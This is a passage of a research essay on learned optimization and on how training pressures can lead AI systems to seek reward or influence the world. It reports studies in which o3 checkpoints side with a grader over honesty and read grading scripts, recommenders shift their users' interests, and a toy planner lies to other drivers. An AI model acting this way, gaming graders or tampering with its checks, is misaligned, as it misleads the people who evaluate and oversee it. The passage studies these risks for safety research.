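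### Overfitting the quality metric

Selecting translations for high scores also favors those that the metric overrates. Suppose a metric's score is a translation's true quality plus a random error, and the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one. If a system picks the highest-scoring of 100 candidates, its choice will on average score about 3.5 points above a typical candidate but be only about 1.8 points better, because half of the apparent gain is error. A rival system that doesn't select by the metric, but whose translations are truly two points better than typical, will score only two points higher and rank below the first system.

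When Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) released automatic scores for the 2025 contest in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, they warned that the scores might favour systems that used quality estimates or minimum Bayes risk decoding to choose among candidate translations. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human judges rated it considerably lower than the top systems. The organisers concluded that automatic scores are biased, though the drop alone doesn't show which technique caused it.

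Some metrics also become less useful as translations improve. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, writes in *North Small Translate* (2026) that older learned metrics such as xCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human judgment. Zouhar and colleagues give the example of Comet QE 22, a 2022 metric that scores a translation without comparing it to a human one. The table compares its scores with the share of examples on which each translator followed all the rules, as checked by a language model.

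| Translator | Examples passed | Comet QE 22 score |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 99.1% | 60.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 64.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% | 65.3 |
| TranslateGemma | 8.5% | 68.8 |
| HY-MT2 | 4.3% | 68.7 |
| Google Translate | 2.9% | 69.8 |

The metric ranks these translators in almost exactly the reverse order. The pass rates exaggerate the human advantage, because the project accepted an example only if most systems failed it and the human translation passed. But bilingual annotators who rated a sample without seeing the rules also favored the human translations, giving them 81 out of 100 and Google Translate's 39. On texts like these, a system that used Comet QE 22 to choose between a human translation and Google Translate's would probably often pick the worse one.

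More specific criteria reduce language models' bias towards their own translations. When models gave translations a general quality score, most favoured their own, and Gemma 4's bias was 27.6% on a scale where zero means no bias. Its bias fell to 8.9% when it checked translations against the written rules instead.

### Rewards for influencing readers

If developers train a system on existing human translations, its score depends only on how well it predicts text that someone has already written. The training therefore can't reward an output for its later effects, however much the network knows about people. This is the strongest part of the case that translation is safe, and it holds whether or not the network searches internally.

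Even for advertisements, the standard for a translation is faithfulness to the source. A good translation should be about as persuasive as the original, so the translator has to understand what appeals to readers, but a version that sold twice as much by inventing a discount would be a bad translation. If a company instead trained its system on sales figures, it would directly reward influence over customers. The input and output would still be text in two languages, and people might still call it translation.

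Training on judgments of quality is a less clear case. The *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* describe Direct Quality Optimization, which trains a translation system using a quality-estimation model as a stand-in for human preferences. Human evaluators confirmed that the translations improved. However, Zouhar and colleagues warn that systems can learn to exploit learned metrics, and human raters can also miss errors in fluent text. Training on such scores therefore rewards, to some extent, translations that merely look right. These translations score well by misleading the judge rather than by changing events, but they may also mislead readers, much as Bar-Hillel feared.

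In live conversation, each translation affects what the other person says next. A system scored separately on each sentence gains nothing from influencing the reply. A system trained on its total accuracy over real conversations could score higher by nudging people towards short, simple sentences that are easier to translate, and one trained to keep people using the service could do so by prolonging the conversation. Yao reports that over a third of Google's live translation sessions last more than five minutes, but nothing in the company's statements suggests that it trains on session length. Developers can remove both incentives by training on recorded conversations, where the system's outputs can't change what the speakers say next.

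## What a learned optimizer is directed at: context data or states of the world

A live translation system trained on recorded conversations has no incentive to steer the speakers, but the same network trained on live conversations may have that incentive, even if the job and the languages are the same. So it matters whether a system's choices can affect what its objective measures.

### Fitting data and choosing actions

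A context-directed optimizer, such as a transformer doing in-context regression, searches for settings of an internal model. If φ stands for those settings and the input contains example pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), it looks for the φ that minimizes

Σ ℓ(φ; xᵢ, yᵢ),

where ℓ is the model's error on one example. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a weight of 1 has a total squared error of 5 and a weight of 2 has none. The examples stay the same whichever weight the network tries, so it can reduce the error only by finding a better weight.

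A world-directed optimizer searches for actions. It looks for the action a that maximizes

Σ P(s | a) × V(s),

where the sum runs over possible states s, P(s | a) is the probability that a leads to s, and V(s) is the value that the objective gives to s. Imagine a delivery planner that values only parcels arriving on time. If the motorway gives a 90% chance of that and the back roads 60%, it picks the motorway. But if it can also send messages, telling other drivers that the motorway is closed might raise the chance to 95%, and the formula then favours the lie.

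| System | What it searches over | What its objective refers to | How far ahead it looks | What it could gain from influence outside its input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context regression | Settings of a small internal model | Error on examples already in the input | Not at all | Nothing, unless its answers affect later examples |
| Translation decoder | Wordings of one text | Probability or estimated quality, given the source | To the end of the text | Nothing, unless readers' reactions affect its score |
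| Chess network | Moves, probably including later ones | Good positions in the game | A few moves | A weaker opponent, but no chess move can bring that about |
| Delivery planner | Anything the planner can do | Parcels arriving in the real world | Until the delivery, or longer | Emptier roads, more vans, freedom from interruption |

The translation decoder is a slightly awkward case, both because people wrote its search and because each word it chooses becomes part of its input for the next word. Beam search therefore chooses words partly for their effect on later inputs, but only effects on the rest of the same text count.

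Planning within a game falls somewhere between fitting data and steering the world. Chess moves are actions, and Leela's network seems to look ahead when choosing them. If it does this by search, it selects actions for their effects on a board outside itself. But the rules fully determine which positions can follow, and the network represents nothing outside the game. A human player might win by distracting the opponent, but the network can't plan this because no move on the board corresponds to it. The Sokoban agents are limited in the same way.

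How worrying such a planner is therefore depends on the range of actions and states it models. For example, if a general-purpose model plays chess on a computer where it can edit the file that stores the game, it can also reach a winning position by editing that file.

### One term for both

Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer covers both kinds, since it doesn't require the objective to concern the world. Their narrower illustration is a network that predicts the outcomes of possible plans and searches for one that should lead to a desired outcome. They are most concerned about optimizers whose objectives and procedures "generalize to the real world". In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Hubinger said that the model is "trying to accomplish some objective", which also suggests a planner more than a curve-fitter.

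Von Oswald and colleagues use the same term for transformers that fit a rule to a sequence. They chose "mesa-optimizer" to emphasise that the network acquires the mechanism through training. In their account, the network adjusts a matrix Φ to reduce

Σ ½‖sₜ₊₁ − Φsₜ‖²,

which is the total squared error from predicting each item in the sequence from the one before. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, follow this usage. It is a fair use of the 2019 definition, or at least close to one, but the objective mentions only numbers that are already in the context. A reader who takes these results as evidence of networks with plans for the world would be misreading them.

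When the first regression results came out, people disagreed about whether to call the networks optimizers. The post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* quotes one commenter, davidad, who called the results "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". Another, nostalgebraist, thought it "vacuous" to call a network an optimizer if it can't adapt to a change of objective. One can describe any program as optimizing something, by picking a function that is highest when the program does what it already does. Hubinger and colleagues had made much the same point with the example of a bottle cap, which perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

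The attention layer that takes a gradient step has its objective built in. A step that reduces squared error uses the size of each error, whereas a step that reduces absolute error uses only its sign, and the layer can't switch between them. So nostalgebraist is right that the layer runs one particular update and not gradient descent in general. But the ability to switch objectives doesn't seem to be the most important factor for safety. A network that could fit data using ten different error measures would still only fit data, while a delivery planner with one fixed objective might lie to other drivers.

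### Selection and control

The definition of an optimizer in Hubinger et al. (2019) leaves out systems that steer the world without searching. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) divides optimization into two loose clusters. A selection process, such as gradient descent, can try any candidate and get feedback on it, and only its final choice matters. A control process gets one path through the world, and every decision along it matters. Demski's main example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which might track its target with a simple model of the world and steer by fixed formulas. Such a missile runs no search, so Hubinger et al.'s definition would exclude it.

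A system can do both selection and control. A chess program faces a control problem because every move in the game counts, but it solves the problem by searching internally among many possible moves. Demski compares the difference to the one between a map and a territory. The search finds the best move according to the program's model, but how good the move was depends on the actual game. In 2020 Demski applied the distinction to learned optimizers, using the terms "mesa-search" and "mesa-control".

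This division is independent of the one between data and the world. A transformer that fits weights by repeated gradient steps does selection without steering anything, while a network that works like the missile steers without selection. So finding a search inside a network is neither necessary nor sufficient for the safety worry. Hubinger and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, saying that their real worry is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

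There is still some reason to pay special attention to search, because a network that searches can keep pursuing its objective in unfamiliar situations, whereas a controller made of tuned responses may stop working. Demski thinks a powerful controller could be severely misaligned too, but would not explicitly plan treachery. Demski is also confused about the distinction between selection and control, and suspects they may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

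### Drexler's case for bounded goals

Drexler would respond to the delivery planner by bounding its job. Nick Bostrom had argued that almost any long-term goal gives an agent reason to acquire resources and avoid interference, and he called these convergent instrumental goals. Drexler replies that pursuing them would only make a bounded service perform worse. A translation system that tried to get more servers would finish later and translate its text no better. Drexler adds that the organizations using these services might well pursue such goals themselves.

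This seems right for a system that developers score on one finished job at a time, but it is less clear that bounded training always produces bounded goals. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith asks why a model might develop goals that extend beyond the period that training directly pressures it to care about. The red-door agent shows how this could happen. Training scores it on one maze at a time, but the goal "reach red things" is not limited to a single maze.

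Drexler also argues that people read too much human psychology into reinforcement learning. Rewards shape a system's behaviour during training, but a trained system performs without receiving any, and each released version can be a fixed piece of software. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) similarly traces common intuitions about intelligence to the fact that every earlier example evolved biologically. The point about rewards is correct for most trained systems, but not for a network that takes rewards as part of its input.

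### Contexts that contain actions and rewards

The context in a regression problem contains inputs and outputs that the network's answers don't affect. A context can also record the network's actions and the rewards that followed. Learning from that kind of context, known as in-context reinforcement learning, can change how the network acts as well as what it predicts.

RL², a method that Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016, trains a recurrent network to do this. At each step the network receives its latest observation, previous action and previous reward. It keeps its memory over several episodes of the same problem, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains its weights to increase the total reward across those episodes. The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network new problems. On slot-machine problems, where the player must find out which arm pays best,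 it did about as well as human-designed algorithms for such problems. In mazes shown from a first-person view, it tended to reach the target faster in its second episode than in its first.

A slot-machine problem shows how this differs from regression. Suppose arm A pays 0.6 every time, and arm B is equally likely to be an arm that always pays 1 or one that always pays nothing. Over ten pulls, always choosing A earns 6. Trying B once has an expected payoff of 0.5, but it reveals which kind of arm B is. The player then earns 9 from the remaining pulls if B is good, or 5.4 by going back to A if it isn't, so the expected total over all ten pulls is 7.7. A network trained to maximize the total can therefore learn to accept a lower expected payoff on the current pull to get information. In-context regression never requires this, because the network's answers don't affect which examples it sees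 next.

Algorithm Distillation, which Laskin and colleagues published in 2022, gets a similar result from prediction alone. They recorded the complete learning histories of a reinforcement learning algorithm as it improved, then trained a transformer to predict the next action in these recordings. On new problems, with its own actions and rewards added to its context, the transformer improved from episode to episode without any change to its weights. In some cases it learned from less experience than the algorithm it had imitated.

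This is the clearest way that training on prediction could lead to behaviour directed at the world. The recordings were finished before training began, so the transformer's outputs could not affect its training score by changing later events. It still learned to act in ways that raised rewards, because the algorithm that produced the recordings had done so. Training on recorded data therefore removes the direct reward for influence, but a network can still copy behaviour that was originally learned through such rewards. This is probably a small problem for a system trained on existing translations, and a bigger one for a model trained on text by people who were trying to persuade, sell or win.

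The post on the regression results classes RL² and Algorithm Distillation, like the regression networks, as learned optimization. This makes sense in that all these networks learn while they run, but RL² and Algorithm Distillation don't show much about search. Any competent policy for the slot machine has to depend on past payoffs, just as a program that plays Pong has to depend on where the ball is. Instead of searching, the network might keep a running average for each arm and follow a simple rule. It is also unclear whether such a network pursues the reward signal or whatever the signal usually accompanies. The same ambiguity affects research on reward-seeking in language models.

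### Outputs that change later inputs

A system can also come to influence the world when its outputs affect the data it later has to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a news recommender that is scored on how well it predicts users' clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict.

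They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the score, and hidden if the learner would not pick up that behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training. A hidden incentive is still present, so a change to the training method can reveal it. They designed two simple tests to see when this happens.

In the supervised test, the learner has no input and guesses two random numbers, both with an average of zero, so the best guess for each on any single step is zero. But whenever the guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number has no randomness on the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, always guessing zero gives an expected total squared error of 2 per step. Always guessing just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the error on that number but removes the error of 1 on the first, so the total falls to about 1.25.

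In the reinforcement learning test, the agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

A defection always earns half a point more than cooperation on the current move, but it lowers the reward on the next move by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −½. The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the immediate reward, so the intended behaviour is to defect. Cooperation shows that the agent's behaviour has adapted to its effect on the future.

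Ordinary gradient methods passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which developers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The scoring rule stayed the same, but the learners now often failed both tests, especially when the population was large and replacements were frequent. A learner that happened to make its own future easier scored well, so the procedure copied it.

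The outer procedure's longer horizon partly explains the cooperation. A different outer procedure, which added up rewards over a number of steps, also produced cooperation, but only when that number was greater than one. But population-based training produced cooperation even when it compared learners after every step. An agent that cooperates now was probably also cooperating on the previous step, so it is already receiving the benefit when the comparison takes place.

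Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, could fail even without an outer procedure. It cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time in three out of five runs, although it too counted only immediate rewards. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −½. In practice, the agent mostly defected after defecting, which earns −½, and cooperated after cooperating, which earns 0, so it could estimate about the same value for both actions.

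None of these learners is a learned optimizer. In the supervised test, the whole learner consists of two adjustable numbers, so any search took place in the training procedure. The task is also about as narrow as possible, with no inputs, a single instance and one correct answer, which makes zero bits by the count of required solutions. Restricting variety would not help, because the problem comes from the link between outputs and later data. Drexler had listed a related question for future research: when could evolutionary pressures cause "perverse strategic behavior in nominally non-agent-like systems"? Population-based training is a small-scale example of such a pressure.

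Moving learners between copies of the environment at every step mostly prevented the failures. A learner that sacrifices something to improve its environment then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. Results on both tests were close to normal, although with ten learners and replacement after every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

It did not work in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation. Some drift was inevitable in this simulation, because showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users became more or less likely to return depending on whether they liked what they saw. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. Higher accuracy does not fully explain these changes, because among equally accurate recommenders with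 accuracy above 60%, those with population-based training had changed their users more.

### Tests for influence on the world

These experiments suggest a general test, which is to change only the consequences of a system's outputs, keep what it is supposed to predict or produce the same, and check whether its behavior changes.

Giving a trained network the same input and changing only what happens afterwards would not show what it is directed at. Its fixed weights and its input determine its output, apart from any random sampling, so even a network that plans for outcomes in the world would give the same answer. A useful test has to give the network some way to learn about the change.

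One way to tell is to train copies of the learner on versions of the supervised test with variances from 0 to 1. A guess above 0.5 lowers the expected loss only if it removes a variance greater than 0.25. A learner that only fits the data should guess about zero for the second number at every variance, while one that exploits its influence should switch to guesses above 0.5 once the variance passes 0.25. For live translation, a developer could train one copy on recorded conversations and another on live ones, score both in the same way, and check whether the second steers speakers towards sentences that are easy to translate.

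A network that learns from its context can also get the information from that context. An RL² agent should choose differently if its history shows the same action leading to a different reward. For a translation system, a developer could add a note saying that the reader will place a large order if the text sounds enthusiastic, then check whether the translation becomes more enthusiastic than the source. That result would be harder to interpret, since the system might take the note as an instruction about tone. Researchers who understand a network's internals well enough could instead edit its representation of an outcome directly, much as Bush and colleagues edited the Sokoban agent's plans.

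The regression transformers would presumably show no effect in any of these tests, because their training sequences don't depend on their answers. That would change if a company used a network's predictions to decide which data to collect next and then trained the network further on that data. The task would still be regression, but some answers would lead to easier problems.

A positive result shows that training produced behaviour that depends on its consequences, but not that the network searches for that behaviour, as the Q-learning agents demonstrate. A negative result is less reliable. Krueger and colleagues kept their tests simple because a learner may fail to exploit an incentive through limited capacity, too little training or chance. In the news simulation, recommenders below 60% accuracy showed no extra drift from population-based training, so a small prototype could pass a test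 that the finished system would fail.

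## Training across many tasks and the strategies it selects

Training on many different tasks might teach a network something that varied instances of a single task would not. The earlier formula for run-time search can't settle this, because it counts a new maze and a new game each as one more instance. But an agent that has to reach many kinds of goal may need a general model of its surroundings, and an agent scored by many kinds of grader may benefit from working out what earns reward. Mathematical work partly supports the claim about needing a model, while the case for reward-seeking still rests mainly on toy models.

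### Goals that require a model of the environment

Richens and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The agent in the proof is a policy that receives a goal and the current state. Each goal is a sequence of simple steps, such as getting the environment into one state and then into another, and its depth is roughly the number of steps. The agent can be imperfect, but for every goal up to a given depth, its chance of success must be at least some fixed fraction of the best possible chance.

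The environment must be a fully observable Markov decision process with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. The agent must always take the same action in the same situation.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a button opens a door 70% of the time, and a researcher who can see only the agent's behavior wants to learn that figure. The researcher lets the agent pick one of two goals for the next 100 presses: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. A competent agent picks "more than" when k is 50 and "at most" when k is 90. It switches at about 70, so the switching point reveals the probability. Doing this for every state and action gives a complete model of the environment. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for goals of depth n, so making the estimate ten times as accurate takes goals 100 times as deep.

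Agents with short-term goals don't have to know this much. If button A opens the door 70% of the time and button B 20%, an agent that only wants the door open on the next press will choose A. It would do the same if the figures were 99% and 98%, so its choice reveals little more than which button is better. Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can recover the probabilities from an agent that is only good at one-step goals. An agent with a single long-term goal can need just as little knowledge. If it must open the door as often as possible in a year, it can also keep pressing A. Some single goals are hard enough to require an accurate model, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent with a single goal has one.

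This result seems to support restricting tasks, because a service with one bounded goal can do without the model that a general agent must have. However, the theorem is about what information a policy contains, not how the network uses it. A huge table listing the right action for every state and goal would contain a model in this sense, but it would never predict or search. So an agent can satisfy the theorem without being a world-directed optimizer, which selects actions for their effects outside itself.

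The theorem also doesn't require many tasks in the everyday sense. It requires a range of goals in one environment, which a developer could pack into a single task. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random. It also proves that less general agents contain enough information for a world model, so an agent doesn't have to master every deep goal first.

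### Experiments with many tasks

In the best-known large experiment, Bauer and colleagues at DeepMind (2023) used reinforcement learning to train an agent called AdA on a vast space of generated tasks in a simulated 3D world. They then froze its weights and gave it tasks it had never seen. AdA tried things out, used what it found, and improved over repeated attempts about as fast as human players. It adapted better with a larger network, a longer memory and a richer set of training tasks. This is the same kind of learning as in RL², on a much larger scale. But the goals, objects and rules of AdA's tasks varied together, so it is hard to tell which kind of variety produced the result.

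A later experiment separates them. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, built a grid world called Banyan, in which an agent makes a goal object by combining and transforming other objects. They could change three things independently:

- the layout, meaning the walls and where the objects start
- the identities of the objects in a recipe
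- the shape of the recipe, which fixes what the agent has to make first and which parts it then combines

The agent sees the whole grid and the goal object but not the recipe. It gets a reward of 1 for making the goal object and −1 for a combination that uses up something it needed.

In the first experiments, agents trained on one set of tasks and then moved to new ones. Seth and colleagues measured how much the success rate changed at the move, so an agent that fell from 80% to 30% would score −0.5. The change was closer to zero when the first set had more layouts, object identities or recipe shapes. In a version where the agent pushes objects by bumping into them, the change also shrank, from about −0.95 after training on one recipe to −0.5 after training on 1,000.

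With more recipe shapes, training on the new tasks also left agents better at the old ones, while more layouts or objects made no visible difference to this. Seth and colleagues' explanation is that an agent can reuse one order of steps across layouts and objects, but each new shape needs its own order. New layouts are closer to instance variation and new shapes to task diversity, so this is some evidence that the two have different effects. It also fits the idea that the variety of required solutions matters more than the number of cases.

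The results were different when agents went through ten sets of tasks in a row. With 16 layouts and 16 shapes in each set, the success rate at the end of a set rose from about 69% on the first to 94% on the tenth. With 256 of each, agents started every new set at about the level they had reached on the previous one but then hardly improved, reaching 79% by the end of the third set and 81% by the end of the tenth. Meanwhile, their success rate on the first set, which they had stopped practising, rose from 77% to 93%.

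Larger networks, a transformer, and three continual-learning methods did not remove this plateau. It also appeared in Kinetix, a set of physics puzzles with motors and thrusters. Seth and colleagues think the agents keep refining what all the tasks have in common, to the detriment of what is specific to the current set. Similarly, the regression networks above their diversity threshold kept a general solution even though memorising would have scored better. Part of the difference between 94% and 81% may arise simply because 256 combinations of layout and shape are much easier to specialise in than 65,536.

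Seth and colleagues measured success rates and the errors in agents' predictions of future reward. These measurements don't show what the agents compute, so we can't tell from them whether an agent plans backwards from the goal object or has memorised which objects usually come first.

### A toy model of reward-seeking

Some strategies could help with almost any task that has a grader. For example, a language model might predict what the grader will check and write its answer to match. *Physics of RL*, a post from early 2026, calls a model a reward-seeker if it habitually reasons about wanting reward and acts accordingly. Reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce a reward-seeker, because a model can earn high reward without ever representing reward. In the extreme case, it could memorise good actions for every training environment.

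*Physics of RL* treats the outcome as a competition between attempts that involve reward-seeking reasoning and attempts that use only local skill, meaning competence at that particular environment. The skill gap is the average reward with reward-seeking reasoning minus the average reward without it. If a model passes 80% of coding problems when it thinks about the tests and 40% when it doesn't, the gap is 0.4.

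Learnability is how fast each skill improves with practice. A skill gets practice only when the model uses it, so the more common approach has more chances to improve. Reward-seeking can therefore win even with no initial advantage, if the model improves at it quickly enough. Transfer is how much a change in one environment carries over to another. The post assigns separate transfer values to the habit of reward-seeking, the skill of doing it well, and the local skills.

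A stripped-down version shows how these fit together. If p is the share of attempts with reward-seeking reasoning, let its log-odds rise at a rate equal to the skill gap:

d/dt log(p / (1 − p)) = skill gap.

Suppose p starts at 1% and the gap at 0.4, and local skill closes the gap steadily over ten units of training. The log-odds rise by 0.4 × 10 / 2 = 2 in total, which takes reward-seeking from 1% to only 7% of attempts. Now suppose there are N such environments, and training in one also raises the log-odds in every other by a tenth as much. If local skills don't transfer at all, the total rise in each environment is

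2 × (1 + 0.1 × (N − 1)).

The table shows the resulting share of reward-seeking. In the middle column, each environment gets the ten units of training it takes for local skill to catch up, so total training grows with N. In the last column, all the environments share 100 units.

| Environments | Ten units of training each | 100 units in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% |
| 10 | 31% | 31% |
| 20 | 77% | 44% |
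| 100 | Over 99.9% | 39% |

Reward-seeking prevails in the middle column because every environment reinforces it a little, while each local skill is reinforced only in its own environment. The post also assumes that training continues until the skills stop improving. With a fixed compute budget, adding environments favors reward-seeking at first, because each local skill gets less practice, but the benefit then levels off and slightly reverses. Claiming that diversity favors reward-seeking at fixed compute is therefore a stronger claim, and whether it holds depends on how well reward-seeking transfers between environments.

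The result also depends on local skills transferring poorly. If they transferred as well as the reward-seeking habit does, they would catch up sooner by the same factor that speeds up reward-seeking, and the total rise would be 2 for any N. This suggests distinguishing tasks from instances by how well skills transfer between them, whatever they are called. Skill at one maze transfers almost completely to the next, so a thousand mazes act much like a single environment. Skill at chess is little use in organic chemistry, so adding chemistry to chess favors anything that works in both.

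The post then simulates environments that differ from one another. Reward-seeking increased with the number of environments as long as it gave an advantage on average and transferred no worse than local skills. More environments could offset a lower starting probability, and each tenfold drop in that probability multiplied the number needed by about the same factor.

Variety in training usually helps developers remove a wrong objective, as adding blue doors does for the agent that seeks red things. Reward-seeking is different because a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards scores well in every environment, even when the grading criteria differ. Adding tasks can therefore eliminate narrow substitutes for the intended goal without eliminating reward-seeking.

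The same argument applies to any strategy that is useful on every task, including harmless ones such as arithmetic (an example from one commenter on the post) or checking one's work. Reward-seeking would have to offer something beyond these, and it may not where the grader is accurate and the instructions are clear. Another commenter wanted the post's model to include a penalty for the extra reasoning, because a reward-seeker that still needs all the local skills gains little from it. The post lists several unrealistic assumptions, including that getting better at a task in one way of working doesn't help with the other, although an AI that becomes a better programmer would presumably benefit in both.

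### Traits that spread because they accompany reward

Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a general framework, called trait selection decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework breaks down the change in how often a trait appears during reinforcement learning into the training pressures that cause it, and quantifies each one. They wanted to measure which pressures matter rather than argue about it, and they checked the framework against actual training in several reinforcement learning pipelines.

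The framework predicts that more varied training, at fixed compute, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. In the last column of the table, this prediction holds from one environment to 20 and then fails, though with different values for transfer it could hold for many more environments. The framework's success in accounting for changes in traits is good evidence for its bookkeeping, but predicting the effect of diversity also requires the right values for how well each strategy performs and transfers.

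A simpler formalism from the previous month shows how selection can spread a trait that nobody rewards. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, found that the average level of a trait, T, changes in one training step by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs].

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to become more likely. The second term covers changes in s for the same answer, and it is zero for any trait that can be judged from the text alone. Evolutionary biologists call this the Price equation.

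Suppose 20% of a model's answers sound very confident. Of these, 80% are correct, compared with 50% of the rest, so 56% of all answers are correct. If a training step makes every correct answer 10% more likely, wrong answers become about 13% less likely, and the share of confident answers rises from 20% to 21.1%, even though confidence was not graded. Such small changes can add up over hundreds of steps.

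Soubki and colleagues tested this with a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a user's hint, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. When at least half the training hints were right, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes.

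This experiment used one narrow task. Following the hint worked across its instances, and training selected that strategy because it was easier than doing the sum. So training can select an undesirable strategy even with a single task. Adding tasks might change which strategies work in all of them, since trusting hints doesn't help in a task without hints.

The starting frequency of a behaviour also matters, as it does in the toy model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this frequency, and how much the reward favours the behaviour, to predict how the behaviour will change during reinforcement learning. In its equation, each part of the reward rises in proportion to how much scores differ among answers to the same prompt. With the equation's constant fitted on a single run, its predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. The developers then used such predictions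 to reduce habits like unnecessary formatting. This is some evidence that simple quantities govern these changes, although formatting is much easier to recognise than a reason for acting.

### Measuring reward-seeking during training

A reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by changing what the model believes about its grader. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The definition covers models that pursue reward either for its own sake or as a means to something else.

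To change a belief, the researchers trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. One copy of the model got documents describing a grader that prefers one way of writing a piece of code and users who prefer another. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding problems and compared how often they used each style. The documents described two opposed parties because, when only one party's preference was mentioned, models tended to infer that everyone else shared it.

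The researchers used documents to convey the grader's preference. Stating it in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise a test. The documents described what each party preferred but not how AI models behave, so the model had no example to imitate. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had learned to please.

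They then applied it to checkpoints (saved copies) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model was supposed to keep a promise of honesty when breaking that promise would let the model finish a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
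|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Log-odds are useful here because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. By this measure, the late checkpoint was more than five times as sensitive as the early one to what it believed the grader rewarded. The early figures need care, since both sets of documents made the early model break far fewer promises than before, probably because so many of the documents mentioned honesty. The late model broke promises about as often as before, unless it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

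Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average from early to late training, though not equally in all of them. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of these against an invented EU law. This comparison controls for the possibility that later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents, which should have made them more sensitive to all the parties.

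A high score still doesn't mean that a model steers the world. Writing code in the style the model thinks a grader likes is much like fitting a translation to its source. Tampering with the grading program, however, would count as steering. Some o3 checkpoints looked for the grading script and read it in up to a third of attempts on the reward-seeking tests. Reading the script doesn't change it, but a model that has found it could then tamper with it.

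Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to make reward-seeking more common, partly because reward-seeking works in so many environments. Their result is consistent with that explanation but doesn't test it, because they compared stages of one run, which differed in the amount of training, and had no matching run with fewer kinds of task. A model trained for as long on a single kind of coding problem might have shown the same rise in reward-seeking.

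The effect may not be universal either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, but did not find it. Olmo 3 may have had too little of this training, or may know too little about how its developers train it, for reasoning about graders to be useful. The attempt was a project for a training course and covered only one model, so it doesn't undermine the o3 result, but it makes generalising from o3 risky. Because it compared a model before and after a stage of training, it too did not test whether the number of tasks matters.

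### Varying the tasks directly

*Physics of RL* sketches an experiment that would come closer. Researchers would take a small language model and a set of environments in which reasoning about reward gives a measurable advantage. They would first train the model to do a little of this reasoning, since it might otherwise be too rare to be selected in a short run. Then they would train copies on one environment at a time, measure how much the skill learned in each carries over to the others, and train further copies on larger and larger subsets. If the toy model is right, reward-seeking should take over from a lower starting frequency when there are more environments.

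To learn whether task diversity has an effect that instance variation can't produce, researchers would also need to give both copies the same amount of training and the same number of distinct problems. One copy could train on 10,000 problems from a single environment, and the other on 100 problems from each of 100 environments. The researchers could then give both copies opposing beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, and test them in environments that neither had trained on. A larger gap in the second copy would be evidence that task diversity matters. Repeating the comparison with environments whose local skills transfer well would help, because the toy model predicts little or no difference there.

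## Narrow services built from broadly trained models

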